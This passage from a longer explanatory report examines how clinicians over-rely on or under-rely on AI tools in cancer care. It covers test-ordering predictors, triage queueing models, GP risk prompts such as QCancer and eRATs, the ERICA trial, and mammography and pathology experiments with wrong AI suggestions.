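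It also depends on doctors continuing to use their own judgement after seeing a low score. Health Education England, the body then responsible for training NHS staff, warned that less experienced clinicians may place too much confidence in information from AI, while experts may be too sceptical of it. A low score could therefore reduce a new doctor's referrals by more than the assumed half, and a senior doctor's by less. General practices have tried real tools that prompt doctors with a patient's cancer risk, and their experience is a better basis for an estimate than an invented clinic.

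Using the model to choose whom to test also hides the cancers it misses. Of 100 patients with cancer, the hospital finds 80 whom the model flagged and five whom doctors referred on their own initiative. The hospital's test records therefore show that the model flagged 80 of 85 cancers, a sensitivity of 94%, when the true figure is 80%. The other 15 patients are found only if they return with worse symptoms. Doctors who see the 94% figure may refer even fewer unflagged patients.

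The hospital could look for missed cancers by testing a random sample of unflagged patients, but this is expensive when only one in 450 has the disease. A sample of 500 would contain about one cancer on average, and often none. If the hospital uses the predictor only to order the tests, it eventually tests everyone and learns which cancers the predictor missed, although the full count takes 50 weeks.

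A patient's condition can also change during a long wait. Someone who had a low score in January may have lost weight by May, so an open route has to include a way to report new symptoms and get a new score. Otherwise the hospital is using an outdated prediction to decide how long the patient waits.

### Enough tests to reach the end of the list

A hospital that uses the predictor only to set the order of testing must eventually test the unflagged patients too. Suppose 250 new patients join the list each week and the hospital can still do 200 tests. About 27 of the new patients are flagged and go first, leaving 173 tests for 223 unflagged patients. The unflagged queue grows by 50 people every week, and some of them may never be tested. The hospital is then using the model to select who gets tested, even if its managers still say it only sets the order.

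Testing flagged patients first can still be better than testing in random order, even if the hospital never finishes the list. If money runs out after 20 weeks, the hospital will have tested every flagged patient and about a third of the others, and found roughly 87 cancers. Testing in random order would have found 40. But 13 patients with cancer would not be tested, and their doctors may have stopped looking for it because they expected a test.

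Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023) at the US Food and Drug Administration studied the same trade-off for medical scans. In *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, they used queueing theory to model software that moves suspicious scans to the front of a radiologist's list. They found that the software saves more time in busy, short-staffed settings.

The simplest model has one radiologist, no emergencies and the same average reading time for all scans. The average wait is then the average reading time multiplied by ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the radiologist's time that incoming scans take up. If a scan takes 10 minutes and ρ is 0.5, the average wait without software is 10 minutes, so software can save little time. If ρ is 0.95, the average wait is 190 minutes. With the cancer predictor's accuracy and prevalence, flagged scans would wait about one minute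 and the others about 213. Both the time saved for flagged scans and the delay added to the others are largest where staff are busiest.

The queue may also contain people with other serious diseases. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) extended the model to several diseases and several devices. In its analysis of brain imaging, triage software significantly reduced waits for the conditions it was designed to find but could substantially delay the diagnosis of other urgent conditions. In the cancer clinic, a patient with a serious bowel disease would probably be unflagged and wait 2.7 weeks longer for a reason unrelated to medical need.

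Mastrianni and colleagues compared two ways of combining devices. One puts all flagged scans in a single priority group, and the other ranks the diseases by how quickly they need treatment. Ranking generally saved more time for the most urgent conditions but caused longer delays for patients lower down. The researchers assumed that the software does not change how long radiologists take to read a scan. If radiologists hurry through unflagged scans, waits will be shorter than calculated, but the radiologists may miss more disease.

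Pressure on staff also gives hospitals a reason to use the predictor for more than deciding whom to test first. Cancer Research UK (2023) noted that the NHS was already missing its cancer waiting-time targets, and suggested that AI could reduce backlogs and free up doctors' time if it could perform some diagnostic tasks. Changing the order of testing doesn't free up any time, because every patient still gets a test. Using the predictor to select who gets tested saves almost 9,000 tests, and using it in place of the test saves all 10,000, but the uses that save the most work also leave the most errors uncorrected. Hospitals that sort screening mammograms with AI face the same trade-off when they decide how many human readers each scan gets.

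### More testing and overdiagnosis

One objection is that calling the model a way to prioritise tests makes it easier to justify testing more people. Ordering makes sense only if all 10,000 patients should have the test anyway. If their doctors would otherwise have tested 1,000 of them, a plan to test everyone means 9,000 additional tests. Some tests are invasive, and even a harmless one takes time and money and can cause worry. The plan should therefore be compared with what the hospital would have done without the model. For patients already on a waiting list for the test, ordering adds no tests.

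A more serious objection is overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused symptoms or death. *Artificial intelligence is prone to overdiagnosis* (Riboldi, 2020) reports an argument by Adewole Adamson and Gilbert Welch. Developers train models on images that pathologists have labelled "cancer" or "not cancer", but some abnormalities that meet the definition of cancer would never have harmed the patient. AI also makes image analysis faster and cheaper, which may encourage doctors to request more tests and so find more of these harmless cancers. *AI Could Aid Cancer Diagnosis, but Caution Is Needed* (Adamson, 2021) makes the same point about detecting tumours at their earliest stages.

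Assuming a perfect test does not answer this objection, because a test can perfectly identify what pathologists call cancer without showing which cancers will do harm. Suppose 20 of the 100 cancers are harmless, and both the model and the doctors detect them at the same rate as the others. Unaided doctors find 50 cancers, 10 of them harmless. With selection they find 85, 17 of them harmless. Twenty-eight more people get a diagnosis that could help them, and seven more may go through unnecessary treatment.

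If the hospital was going to test all 10,000 patients anyway, testing them in the predictor's order finds the same 20 harmless cancers as random order, only sooner. The reply to the objection is therefore strong for an existing waiting list but weak for a programme that expands testing. It also fails if the model detects harmless cancers more easily than dangerous ones, because the ordering would then prioritise the patients with the least to gain.

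Adamson and Welch suggest training models to recognise a category between "cancer" and "not cancer". A diverse panel of pathologists would judge each sample, and the model would learn to distinguish samples they all agreed on from those they didn't. Uncertain lesions would then receive further attention and perhaps more cautious treatment. This category would be useful after the definitive test, when a pathologist has tissue to examine, rather than when the clinic is deciding whom to test first. It would help only partly, because pathologists can all agree that a lesion is cancer even if it would never have harmed the patient.

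### A rank read as a verdict

People may also treat a low place in the queue as a sign that the patient is healthy. There is some evidence of this from stroke care. The FDA's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (April 2022) reminded health care providers that software that flags brain scans with a suspected blockage in a large artery is only meant to help radiologists read urgent scans first. Real-world use suggested that providers might not know this, and the agency warned that using the software for diagnosis could lead to missed diagnoses, injury or death.

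The letter stresses that an unflagged scan may still show a blockage and that a physician must still read it. Some devices cannot evaluate every artery in the brain, so a scan may go unflagged only because the software was not designed to check the blocked artery. The letter does not say how many misuses occurred or whether any patients were harmed, so it is evidence that the problem is plausible but not of how common it is. Vivek Bansal, a physician quoted in Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, suggested that any over-reliance might come from teams trying to do the right thing for the patient under time pressure.

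US rules define this type of software narrowly. According to the regulation's text on FindLaw, the software does not point to a specific location in the image or remove cases from the queue, and standard care remains the default for every patient. This definition closely matches using the software to decide which cases come first. But it does not control how radiologists use the device, and one who is short of time can still misread the absence of a flag as reassurance. Police officers have made a similar mistake with facial recognition, arresting people based on matches that were supposed to serve only as leads.

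In the cancer clinic, a few such decisions would undo much of the benefit of testing everyone. If doctors cancelled the tests of 30% of unflagged patients because the model ranked them low, about six of the 20 cancers would still be missed. Patients may also skip the appointment themselves if they learn that their case is a low priority and feel better six months later.

The hospital could make this less likely by showing doctors an appointment date instead of a risk score, and by requiring anyone who cancels a test to give a reason first. The wording of the output may also matter. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024) cites research in which prescriptive advice biased decisions more than descriptive evidence did. Physicians in the study therefore saw predicted outcomes rather than treatment recommendations, but the study still found evidence of automation bias.

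Showing less information can cause new errors. In selective prediction, a system withholds its output when it is too uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that selective prediction reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, possibly because people assume that nothing is wrong when they see no output. A hospital that hides low scores should therefore tell its doctors that an unflagged patient is still waiting for a test, and give them the test date.

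## Cancer-risk prompts in general practice

In the UK, most people with cancer first take their symptoms to a general practitioner (GP), who decides whether to refer them for hospital tests. Several software tools now prompt GPs to consider cancer during a consultation. Like the invented clinic's selection policy, a prompt affects who gets a test. Nobody goes through a list to reach the patients who triggered no prompt.

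### Six tools under assessment

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), a public body that advises the health service in England, is assessing six of these tools. Its final scope for the assessment, *Clinical decision support technologies for identifying possible cancer during primary care consultations* (2026), explains the need for them. Screening accounts for less than 10% of new cancer diagnoses. About 20% of patients are diagnosed after an emergency, and around a third of those had already seen a GP several times.

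NHS England's *Supporting GPs with electronic cancer decision support (CDS) tools* describes such software as an aid for use with patients the GP already believes are at risk. NICE is particularly interested in consultations where the GP does not suspect cancer, so it included only tools that start automatically.

| Tool | Information it uses | What triggers a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| QCancer | Symptoms and risk factors | A risk of 2% or more for any one cancer |
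| Electronic Risk Assessment Tools (eRATs) | Coded symptoms and laboratory results | A risk of 2% or more for any of seven cancers |
| Ardens Clinical | Coded data | Selected scenarios based on referral guidelines |
| Clinical Digital Resource Collaborative | Coded data | Criteria in national or local guidelines |
| C the Signs | Coded data and free-text notes | Possible cancer, judged by national or local guidelines |
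| LEO | Coded data and free-text notes | Criteria in national or local guidelines |

QCancer and the eRATs calculate a risk and leave the next step to the GP. C the Signs also selects an action, by recommending tests or a referral route. In the experiments that Onnasch and colleagues combined, automation failures did the most harm when the system selected actions as well as analysing information. The main studies of GPs concern risk scores, so they do not show whether the same is true of cancer referrals.

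NICE says that healthcare professionals remain responsible for the final decision when using any of the six tools. Its descriptions of the tools come from manufacturers, experts and public information, and it has not evaluated them independently.

NICE chose an "early-use" assessment because evidence for all six tools is limited. Such an assessment lets it recommend a tool for a fixed period while more evidence is gathered. The latest step on its project timeline is the final scope, dated 23 July (NICE, 2026). NICE does not appear to have published any recommendation since then, even in draft.

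### From a patient's record to a 2% prompt

The risk algorithms are much older than the assessment. Willie Hamilton developed the one behind the eRATs, and Julia Hippisley-Cox developed QCancer. *Clinical Decision Support Tool for Cancer (CDS) Project* (Moffat, Ironmonger and Green, 2014) evaluated an early project that used both.

Both estimate a patient's risk from the records of past patients. If 10,000 past patients had a certain combination of symptoms and 200 of them turned out to have bowel cancer, a new patient with the same combination has an estimated risk of 2%. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value. Few past patients match a new patient exactly, so developers use statistical models to combine the factors.

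The eRATs cover people aged 40 and over and use coded symptoms and laboratory results from the past year. They estimate the risk of lung, bowel, pancreatic, bladder, kidney and ovarian cancer, with a combined estimate for oesophageal and stomach cancer. QCancer covers more cancers and also takes account of age, sex, smoking, family history, postcode and other illnesses. When its prompt appears, it offers the GP a template for a referral, further tests or follow-up.

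NICE's guideline on suspected cancer, NG12, sets the threshold for urgent referral at a 3% risk. At that risk, GPs refer about 33 people for each cancer found, as Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues (2025) note in *Determinants of physicians’ referrals for suspected cancer given a risk-prediction algorithm*.

Any such threshold implies a judgement about benefits and costs. Let B be the benefit of referring a patient who has cancer, and C the cost of referring one who does not. At a risk of p, a referral is worth making if:

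p × B > (1 − p) × C

The two sides are equal when B is about 32 times C at a risk of 3%, and 49 times C at a risk of 2%. A prompt is much less burdensome than a referral, because the GP can dismiss it after a question or two, so it can reasonably appear at a lower risk.

NICE gives a more practical reason for the gap. The prompt appears below 3% so that the GP can check for other features that would raise the risk. Suppose a patient's record gives a 2.2% risk of bowel cancer, and the GP then learns of unrecorded weight loss. If weight loss doubles the odds of cancer, the risk rises to 4.3%, and the patient qualifies for referral. The same weight loss would raise another patient's risk from 1.6% to 3.1%, but a recorded risk of 1.6% triggers no prompt, so the GP may never ask about weight loss.

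Patients can also fall below the threshold because their risk is spread over several cancers. Both tools trigger a prompt when the risk of any single cancer reaches 2%. A patient with a 1.5% risk of each of three cancers has about a 4.5% chance of having one of them, but triggers no prompt. This could easily happen with vague symptoms such as tiredness, which GPs also find hardest to recognise as signs of cancer.

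### Symptoms missing from the record

GPs can record a symptom by choosing a code from a standard list or by typing a note. If a GP types "more tired than usual, trousers loose" and adds no code, a tool that uses only coded data will calculate the risk as if the patient had never mentioned either symptom.

Burns, Fletcher and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical decision making and risk appraisal using electronic risk assessment tools*, interviewed 18 GPs who used the eRATs. One said GPs do not regularly code symptoms such as diarrhoea, and another called the coding completely unreliable. The GPs thought they mostly coded symptoms they already considered significant. If so, a prompt is less likely to appear when the GP has overlooked cancer than when the GP is already thinking about it.

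NICE warns that people who experience health inequalities may be less likely to have their symptoms recognised, documented or coded. For example, people with learning disabilities who have "red flag" symptoms are less likely than other patients to get an urgent referral. A tool that relies on coded data could miss the same people their doctors miss.

The eRATs normally recalculate risks overnight, so a score also leaves out anything the patient says during the consultation. If a patient first mentions blood in the urine on Tuesday, the score on the screen still dates from Monday night. The GP can enter the symptom and open the tool to get a new score, but a GP who does so is probably already considering cancer. Otherwise, the new score can prompt a GP only at a later appointment, which may be months away.

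Some of the tools can check again later for patients who were missed. LEO can search the records outside clinic hours for people who met the referral criteria but were not flagged during their appointment. It uses language models to extract symptoms from typed notes and fixed rules to compare them with the guidelines, so it could find a typed mention of loose trousers. Ardens Clinical offers scheduled reports with a similar purpose, but it uses only coded data, so repeating the search will not reveal a symptom that nobody coded.

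A complete record would not solve the problem if the algorithm itself missed cancers. *Decision support tools for pancreatic cancer detection* tested two UK tools and one Australian algorithm on past records from Australian general practices. None of the three reliably identified the patients who had pancreatic cancer, though the UK tools may do better on the British records they were designed for. Because the researchers knew who had cancer, they could count the patients each tool would have missed, but they could not tell whether GPs would have referred those patients anyway or decided against it because no prompt appeared.

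### Referral decisions with a risk score

Kostopoulou and colleagues tested how a risk score changes GPs' decisions. They gave 200 GPs, seven of them trainees, written descriptions of nine invented patients who might have bowel cancer. For each patient, the GPs rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to make an urgent referral, and judged whether the cancer risk was negligible, low, medium or high. They then saw the patient's QCancer risk estimate and could revise both answers.

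On average, the estimate made GPs slightly less likely to refer. They left three-quarters of the 1,800 referral answers unchanged, moved 268 away from referral and 176 towards it. Most of the net change came from GPs who had been undecided. "Uncertain" answers fell from 291 to 236, while answers against referral rose from 341 to 408. Answers in favour of referral fell only slightly, from 1,168 to 1,156.

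The researchers called an answer appropriate if it agreed with the 3% threshold. When they counted "uncertain" as inappropriate, the share of appropriate answers rose from 68.7% to 74.7%. It rose only from 84.6% to 86.5% when they excluded the uncertain answers, and this increase narrowly missed statistical significance. The main benefit was therefore to help GPs decide.

However, the researchers also used QCancer to decide which answers were appropriate, so a GP who followed every estimate would have got a perfect score. None of the estimates was wrong by this standard, so the experiment cannot show how often GPs would follow a wrong one.

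The experiment cannot detect omission errors either, because every patient came with a risk estimate. Three of the patients had a risk of 1% to 2%. The real tools would generally show no prompt at that level, but the GPs in the experiment saw the number. To measure omission errors, researchers could give the same descriptions to two groups of GPs, one with no tool and one with a tool that sometimes shows no prompt. If the GPs with the tool referred fewer of the patients who had cancer but triggered no prompt, the missing prompts would be the likely reason.

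None of the nine patients had a risk between 2% and 3%, the range in which GPs are prompted to look for more evidence before deciding. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether GPs respond to a prompt in that range by asking further questions, referring the patient immediately or doing nothing.

### Which attitudes predicted referral

After the nine cases, the GPs rated the benefits and harms of urgent referrals in general. Those who saw greater benefits for patients were more likely to refer, and this rating was the strongest predictor of referral. Each step up the four-point benefit scale went with an increase of 0.30 on the five-point referral scale. The benefits and harms GPs saw for the health service or society predicted referral more weakly. The researchers found no evidence that benefits or harms to the GP or the practice made a difference.

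GPs were also more likely to refer if they considered missing a cancer much worse than referring someone unnecessarily. The researchers asked separately how many referrals of people without cancer would be acceptable for one diagnosis. The median answer was 33, equivalent to a threshold of about 2.9%, which is almost the same as NICE's. But 17% of GPs would accept 90 or more, equivalent to a threshold of about 1.1% or lower. Neither these answers nor the GPs' tolerance of uncertainty predicted how they handled the nine cases.

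The GPs gave their ratings after making the referral decisions, so some may have adjusted their stated values to fit. The researchers also matched each decision with the benefits and harms the GP saw at the patient's judged level of risk, so part of the link reflected risk. After the researchers controlled for judged risk, the coefficient for patient benefits halved to 0.15 but remained statistically significant.

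Seeing the risk estimates did not significantly weaken the influence of these values. This is consistent with two earlier experiments described by Kostopoulou and colleagues, which were run about a year apart. Among the 165 GPs who took part in both, readiness to refer tended to carry over from bowel cancer to cancers of the upper digestive tract, but skill at picking out the patients who needed referral did not. Two GPs who see the same risk estimate for a patient may still differ on whether to refer.

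### A third party in the consultation

Burns and colleagues interviewed 18 GPs about their experience of eRATs in real appointments, all in practices that had the tools as part of a clinical trial. The GPs valued the prompts as a defence against missing a cancer, and one called them part of the "armoury". The prompts protected the doctor as well as the patient, since a GP with a lot to think about might otherwise overlook a pattern.

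The GPs also felt the prompts complicated consultations and caused anxiety. One described needing "three heads", to consider the computer's prompts, the patient's thoughts and their own. Someone who has come about a painful knee may not want to spend the appointment discussing cancer, and most of the GPs felt the patient's own concerns should come first. Some thought the prompts undermined their clinical judgement.

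GPs disagreed about whether to tell patients their risk score. Some thought patients had a right to know it, while others worried that patients would misunderstand a percentage or find it frightening. GPs were more comfortable discussing the symptoms behind the score.

One GP also asked where responsibility lay once the computer was involved. NICE says it stays with the healthcare professional, but that doesn't settle what a GP should do about a prompt that seems wrong. A GP who expects blame for dismissing it might refer the patient mainly for self-protection, in effect following the prompt instead of their own judgement. Clinical experts told NICE that the tools could increase referrals of people without cancer, who would then face worry, unnecessary tests and, in some cases, radiation from a scan.

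Interviews are a poor way to find omission errors. A GP can recall a prompt that led to a diagnosis, or one that wasted time, but is unlikely to know about a patient whose cancer both the GP and the software missed. The 18 GPs had also volunteered in response to 70 invitations and were fairly new to the tools. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the study did not include GPs who never engaged with the prompts.

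### Ignored prompts and alert fatigue

GPs can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a prompt for a patient who does need tests. Alert fatigue is the gradual loss of attention to warnings that usually turn out not to matter. One of the GPs predicted that their resistance to the prompts would weaken until the prompts went almost unnoticed. This forecast by a recent user shows that the concern is plausible but does not measure the effect.

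GPs have good reason to expect that most prompts will concern patients who don't have the cancer in question. If every prompt corresponded to a 2% risk, this would be true of 49 out of 50 on average. A GP who responded carefully to 50 such prompts would still have a 36% chance of finding no cancer. Many prompts will show a risk above 2%, so GPs should find cancer somewhat more often than these figures suggest.

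The GPs also described prompts that gave them no new information, because the patient had already been tested for the cancer in question, was waiting for tests, or had symptoms with a more likely explanation. Ignoring such prompts can be good practice, so the share of prompts that GPs dismiss is a poor measure of under-reliance. To measure it, researchers would need to find out which patients were later diagnosed with cancer after a GP dismissed a prompt, and whether the GP could reasonably have acted sooner.

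According to NICE, users can switch off the eRATs for a particular cancer if other conditions keep triggering the prompts. This could reduce alert fatigue, but it also removes the warning when the same symptoms are due to cancer, so it can cause omission errors. Removing prompts only for patients who are already waiting for the relevant test would carry less risk, if the software could identify them reliably.

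### The ERICA trial

A large trial called ERICA should provide better evidence of whether the eRATs help patients. *Protocol for a pragmatic cluster randomised controlled trial assessing the clinical effectiveness* describes a plan to assign 530 English general practices at random to use the eRATs or continue with usual care. The main question is whether practices with the tools diagnose a smaller share of cancers at an advanced stage (stage 3 or 4). The researchers planned a trial large enough to detect a fall of 4.8 percentage points across six cancers.

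The ISRCTN registry entry, *Electronic Risk Assessment for Cancer for Patients in General Practice* (2019), lists the trial as completed and gives December 2025 as the intended publication date. It includes no results, and the researchers do not appear to have published any elsewhere.

Unlike the interviews and the experiment with invented patients, the ERICA trial can detect some of the harm from omission errors. Its outcomes include cancers diagnosed in the participating practices whether or not a prompt appeared. If GPs became less vigilant when they saw no prompt, more of their unprompted patients might be diagnosed at an advanced stage or in an emergency. The trial measures both stage and route to diagnosis.

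But a better overall result could hide that harm. Suppose 1,000 patients in practices with the eRATs have one of the six cancers, and 600 of them trigger a prompt while 400 do not. Without the tools, half of each group would have had advanced cancer at diagnosis. With the tools, the share falls to 40% among the prompted patients but rises to 55% among the others. The overall share falls from 50% to 46%, even though 20 more of the unprompted patients have advanced cancer. The outcomes in the registry entry do not include whether each patient triggered a prompt, so they could not be used to separate the two groups.

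The researchers will also compare the stage at diagnosis of six cancers that the trial's eRATs do not cover, to see whether the prompts make GPs more alert to cancer in general. The same comparison could show the opposite, that GPs become less alert to cancers for which the software never prompts them.

Another difficulty is that the main outcome is a proportion. If the prompts led GPs to find additional early cancers that would never have caused harm, the share of cancers diagnosed at an advanced stage would fall even if the number of advanced cancers stayed the same. With 500 advanced cancers out of 1,000, about 106 additional early diagnoses would reduce the share by 4.8 points. The trial also records the total number of diagnoses, which should help show whether this has happened.

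If ERICA finds no benefit, GPs may have ignored useful prompts, or the prompts may have mostly concerned patients whom GPs were already investigating. Earlier diagnoses among prompted patients could also have been offset by later ones among the rest. Better presentation of the prompts might solve the first problem, but the other two would require better data or a way to find patients whom the tools overlook. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could check the records of patients diagnosed with cancer for earlier symptoms, prompts and GP responses.

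## Radiologists and pathologists given wrong suggestions

Radiologists look for disease in scans and X-rays, and pathologists in tissue under a microscope. Software can analyse the same images and show a suggestion beside them. This task is easier to study than a GP's consultation, because researchers can choose images from patients whose diagnosis they already know and observe what the radiologist or pathologist does when the suggestion is wrong. Most of the experiments use mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer.

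### Cancers the software left unmarked

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software, available for mammography since 1998, places marks called prompts on areas that might be cancer. The reader usually examines the mammogram first without prompts, then turns them on, checks for anything overlooked and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. The prompts are meant only to draw attention to an area, and the reader must decide whether it looks like cancer.

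In a British study, 50 readers examined 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, both with and without CAD. On average, the software made no significant difference. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues describe their reanalysis of the data in *Computer Aided Detection*. It showed that correct prompts helped readers and wrong or missing prompts hindered them, which the average had hidden. The software also tended to fail on the same cancers that readers missed unaided.

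The researchers then assembled a set of mammograms with many cancers that the software had missed. Twenty readers from the original study found 61% of the cancers using CAD, while a comparable group who read the same mammograms without it found 73%. The gap was widest in cases where the software had placed no prompts. Readers found 33% of the cancers in these cases with CAD and 54% without it.

Alberdi and colleagues review other studies that found a similar pattern. In one, 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms twice. With CAD, they found more of the visible cancers that the software had marked and fewer of those it had not marked. In the largest study, which covered more than 200,000 patients at 43 American centres, CAD barely improved cancer detection but led to more recalls and biopsies.

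### Why a missing prompt reassures readers

One explanation is that readers search less thoroughly when they expect the software to find things for them. Another is that they notice a suspicious area, can't decide what it is, and take the missing prompt as a sign that it is harmless. Researchers who observed readers saw them use CAD in the second way. One reader said of a prompted area that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go".

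A missing prompt is some evidence that a woman is healthy. Suppose the software marks 90% of cancer cases and 70% of healthy ones, since CAD tools produce many false prompts. A prompt raises the odds of cancer by only 29% (0.9 ÷ 0.7), whereas the absence of a prompt cuts them to a third (0.1 ÷ 0.3). Readers who see false prompts all day may reasonably learn that an unmarked image is more informative than a marked one.

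However, these figures are averages over all cancers. If the software marks only 70% of the cancers that are hard to recognise, the absence of a prompt is no evidence that a woman doesn't have one of them, because 70% of healthy cases have prompts too. A reader hesitating over an ambiguous shadow is probably dealing with such a case, so relying on the absence of a prompt, which works well in other cases, gives false reassurance.

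Describing the software as an aid to detection, not diagnosis, did not control how readers used it. Its labelling warned them not to dismiss a finding because the device had failed to mark it, but Alberdi and colleagues doubt that readers could fully comply, since they may not realise that the prompts influence them. Readers who obeyed the warning could still miss more cancers. If they expect prompts, they may require stronger evidence before judging a finding suspicious on the first look, and then have no recall decision to reverse when no prompt appears.

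### Twelve wrong suggestions in forty

Newer software can mark areas of a mammogram and also suggest a category for the whole image. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested what happens when the suggested category is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Category 2 means a harmless finding, and category 4 means a suspicious one that usually needs a biopsy.

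The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting the categories, but the researchers had chosen them. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the average share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly. The group sizes come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

| Experience | Readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
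|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Someone who copied every suggestion would have rated 28 of the last 40 mammograms correctly, or 70%. Based on the rates in the table, the inexperienced readers rated about 62% of those 40 correctly, the moderately experienced about 64% and the very experienced about 71%. Two of the three groups did worse than the suggestions alone, and the third did about as well. Human checking added little or nothing to overall accuracy, as with Skitka's students, who scored barely better than their aid.

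The drop of 60 percentage points among inexperienced readers combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. Dratsch and colleagues compared mammograms that had right suggestions with mammograms that had wrong ones, and did not measure how well the same radiologists read without suggestions. If inexperienced readers would have rated 60% correctly on their own, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. If they would have rated 40% correctly, the gain was about 40 points and the loss about 20.

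The size of the effect could also be quite different in a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the system was simulated, that the readings had no consequences for patients, and that a 30% error rate is far above that of systems in clinical use. Frequent errors may make participants more cautious, but the ten correct suggestions at the start encouraged trust. A tool that is right 70% of the time would get its first ten suggestions right less than 3% of the time, so the radiologists had good reason to overestimate it. The experiment is strong evidence that radiologists at every level can be misled, but it cannot show how often this happens in screening.

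### Separating the aid's influence from the reader's own errors

A radiologist who misses a cancer that the software also missed might have missed it anyway. To tell whether the software contributed, researchers need to know how well radiologists read the same images without it.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) obtained this baseline with a commercial AI system in *Automation bias in action*. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI, then read the same cases with it six weeks later. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI missed cancer in 14 of them and placed false prompts in another 14.

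For cancers that the AI missed, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Out of 100 such cancers, readers would have missed about 29 on their own and 61 with the AI, so only the extra 32 misses are attributable to the AI. An experiment that tested readers only with AI would have counted all 61 as over-reliance.

Eye-tracking gave some support to the idea that readers searched less with AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, they made 0.44 fixations (brief pauses of the eye) per second with AI and 0.47 without it. This drop is small compared with the fall in sensitivity, so readers may also have seen some of the cancers and dismissed them, as CAD users did.

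Among healthy women whom the AI wrongly flagged, readers correctly cleared 39% when they had AI, up from 21% without it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, takes this as a sign that radiologists are reasonably sceptical of what AI flags. Scepticism would explain why readers ignored the false prompts, but it wouldn't explain why they cleared more of these women with AI than without it.

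The scores on the prompts may explain this. The system marked any area that scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion, so many prompts carried low scores. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one healthy woman's mammogram with three prompts, two scored at 35 and one at 10. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area on it without AI, but only two did so with AI. Readers may have found a score of 35 reassuring.

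A third possibility is that readers became less willing to recall women in the second round. That would lower sensitivity and raise specificity whatever the AI suggested. Because every reader worked without AI first, the design cannot rule this out. A second group that read the cases twice without AI would show how much readers change on their own.

Taib and colleagues conclude that AI thresholds should account for the harm from missed cancers. AuntMinnie reports that they also warn against adding more prompts, because median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no prompts to 34 seconds with four or more. These aims conflict unless the algorithm improves, because lowering the threshold adds false prompts, which make an unmarked image even more reassuring.

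Any of this can happen even when AI does more good than harm. In another eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms. The researchers reported in 2025 that accuracy improved with AI, as readers spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. They called this a more efficient search, which is true as long as the cancer is in an area the AI flags. Large trials in real screening programmes have also found more cancers with AI.

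### Tumour estimates in pathology

A baseline also lets researchers follow individual decisions. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue image. Pathologists do this before some genetic tests, which need enough tumour DNA to work. If they overestimate the percentage, the laboratory may test an unsuitable sample and wrongly report that a mutation is absent.

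The experts assessed 20 images alone and then, at least two weeks later, assessed them again with estimates from a working AI model. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one common kind of DNA sequencing. They looked for negative consultations, in which an expert was right when working alone but switched to a wrong answer that agreed with the AI.

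Of 560 assessments with AI, 38 (about 7%) were negative consultations. In another 29, an expert who had been wrong alone switched to a correct answer that agreed with the AI. Experts therefore lost slightly more correct answers than they gained by switching to agree with the AI. Yet their estimates were closer to the truth on average. Without time pressure, for example, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. Both results are possible because a small change in an estimate near 25% can reverse the decision, while a large improvement elsewhere may not affect it.

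Rosbach and colleagues' 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. A rate of over-reliance would count only the assessments where the AI was wrong, so it would be higher. For example, if the experts had been right alone and the AI wrong in 140 of the 560 assessments, the experts would have given up a correct answer in 27% of those 140.

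The AI also may not have caused all 38 switches. People who estimate the same image twice often give different answers. If experts would have crossed the 25% line on a tenth of those 140 images just by looking again, 14 of the 38 switches would have happened without AI. Counting negative consultations excludes errors that an expert made from the start, but not changes of mind unrelated to the advice.

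Asking for a new answer right after the advice reduces this problem, since readers have little reason to change their minds in between. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, an experiment on reading X-rays, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students. Correct feedback raised it by 13.4 points. But committing to an answer first probably made these readers harder to mislead.

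### Anchoring and time pressure

Experts can also be influenced without switching to the AI's answer. Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a number one has seen. Rosbach and colleagues measured it by modelling each final estimate as a weighted combination of the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's:

final estimate ≈ 0.55 × own estimate + 0.44 × AI estimate

The full model also has a constant and an adjustment for each expert, left out here. An expert who estimated 20% alone and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would end up at about 29%. This is closer to the expert's first estimate than to the AI's, but it crosses the 25% threshold.

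Giving the AI's estimate nearly half the weight can be reasonable, because the average of two independent estimates is often better than either. This is probably partly why the experts' average error fell. Experts make a mistake when they give a poor estimate too much weight. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts still moved towards inaccurate AI estimates, though less than towards accurate ones.

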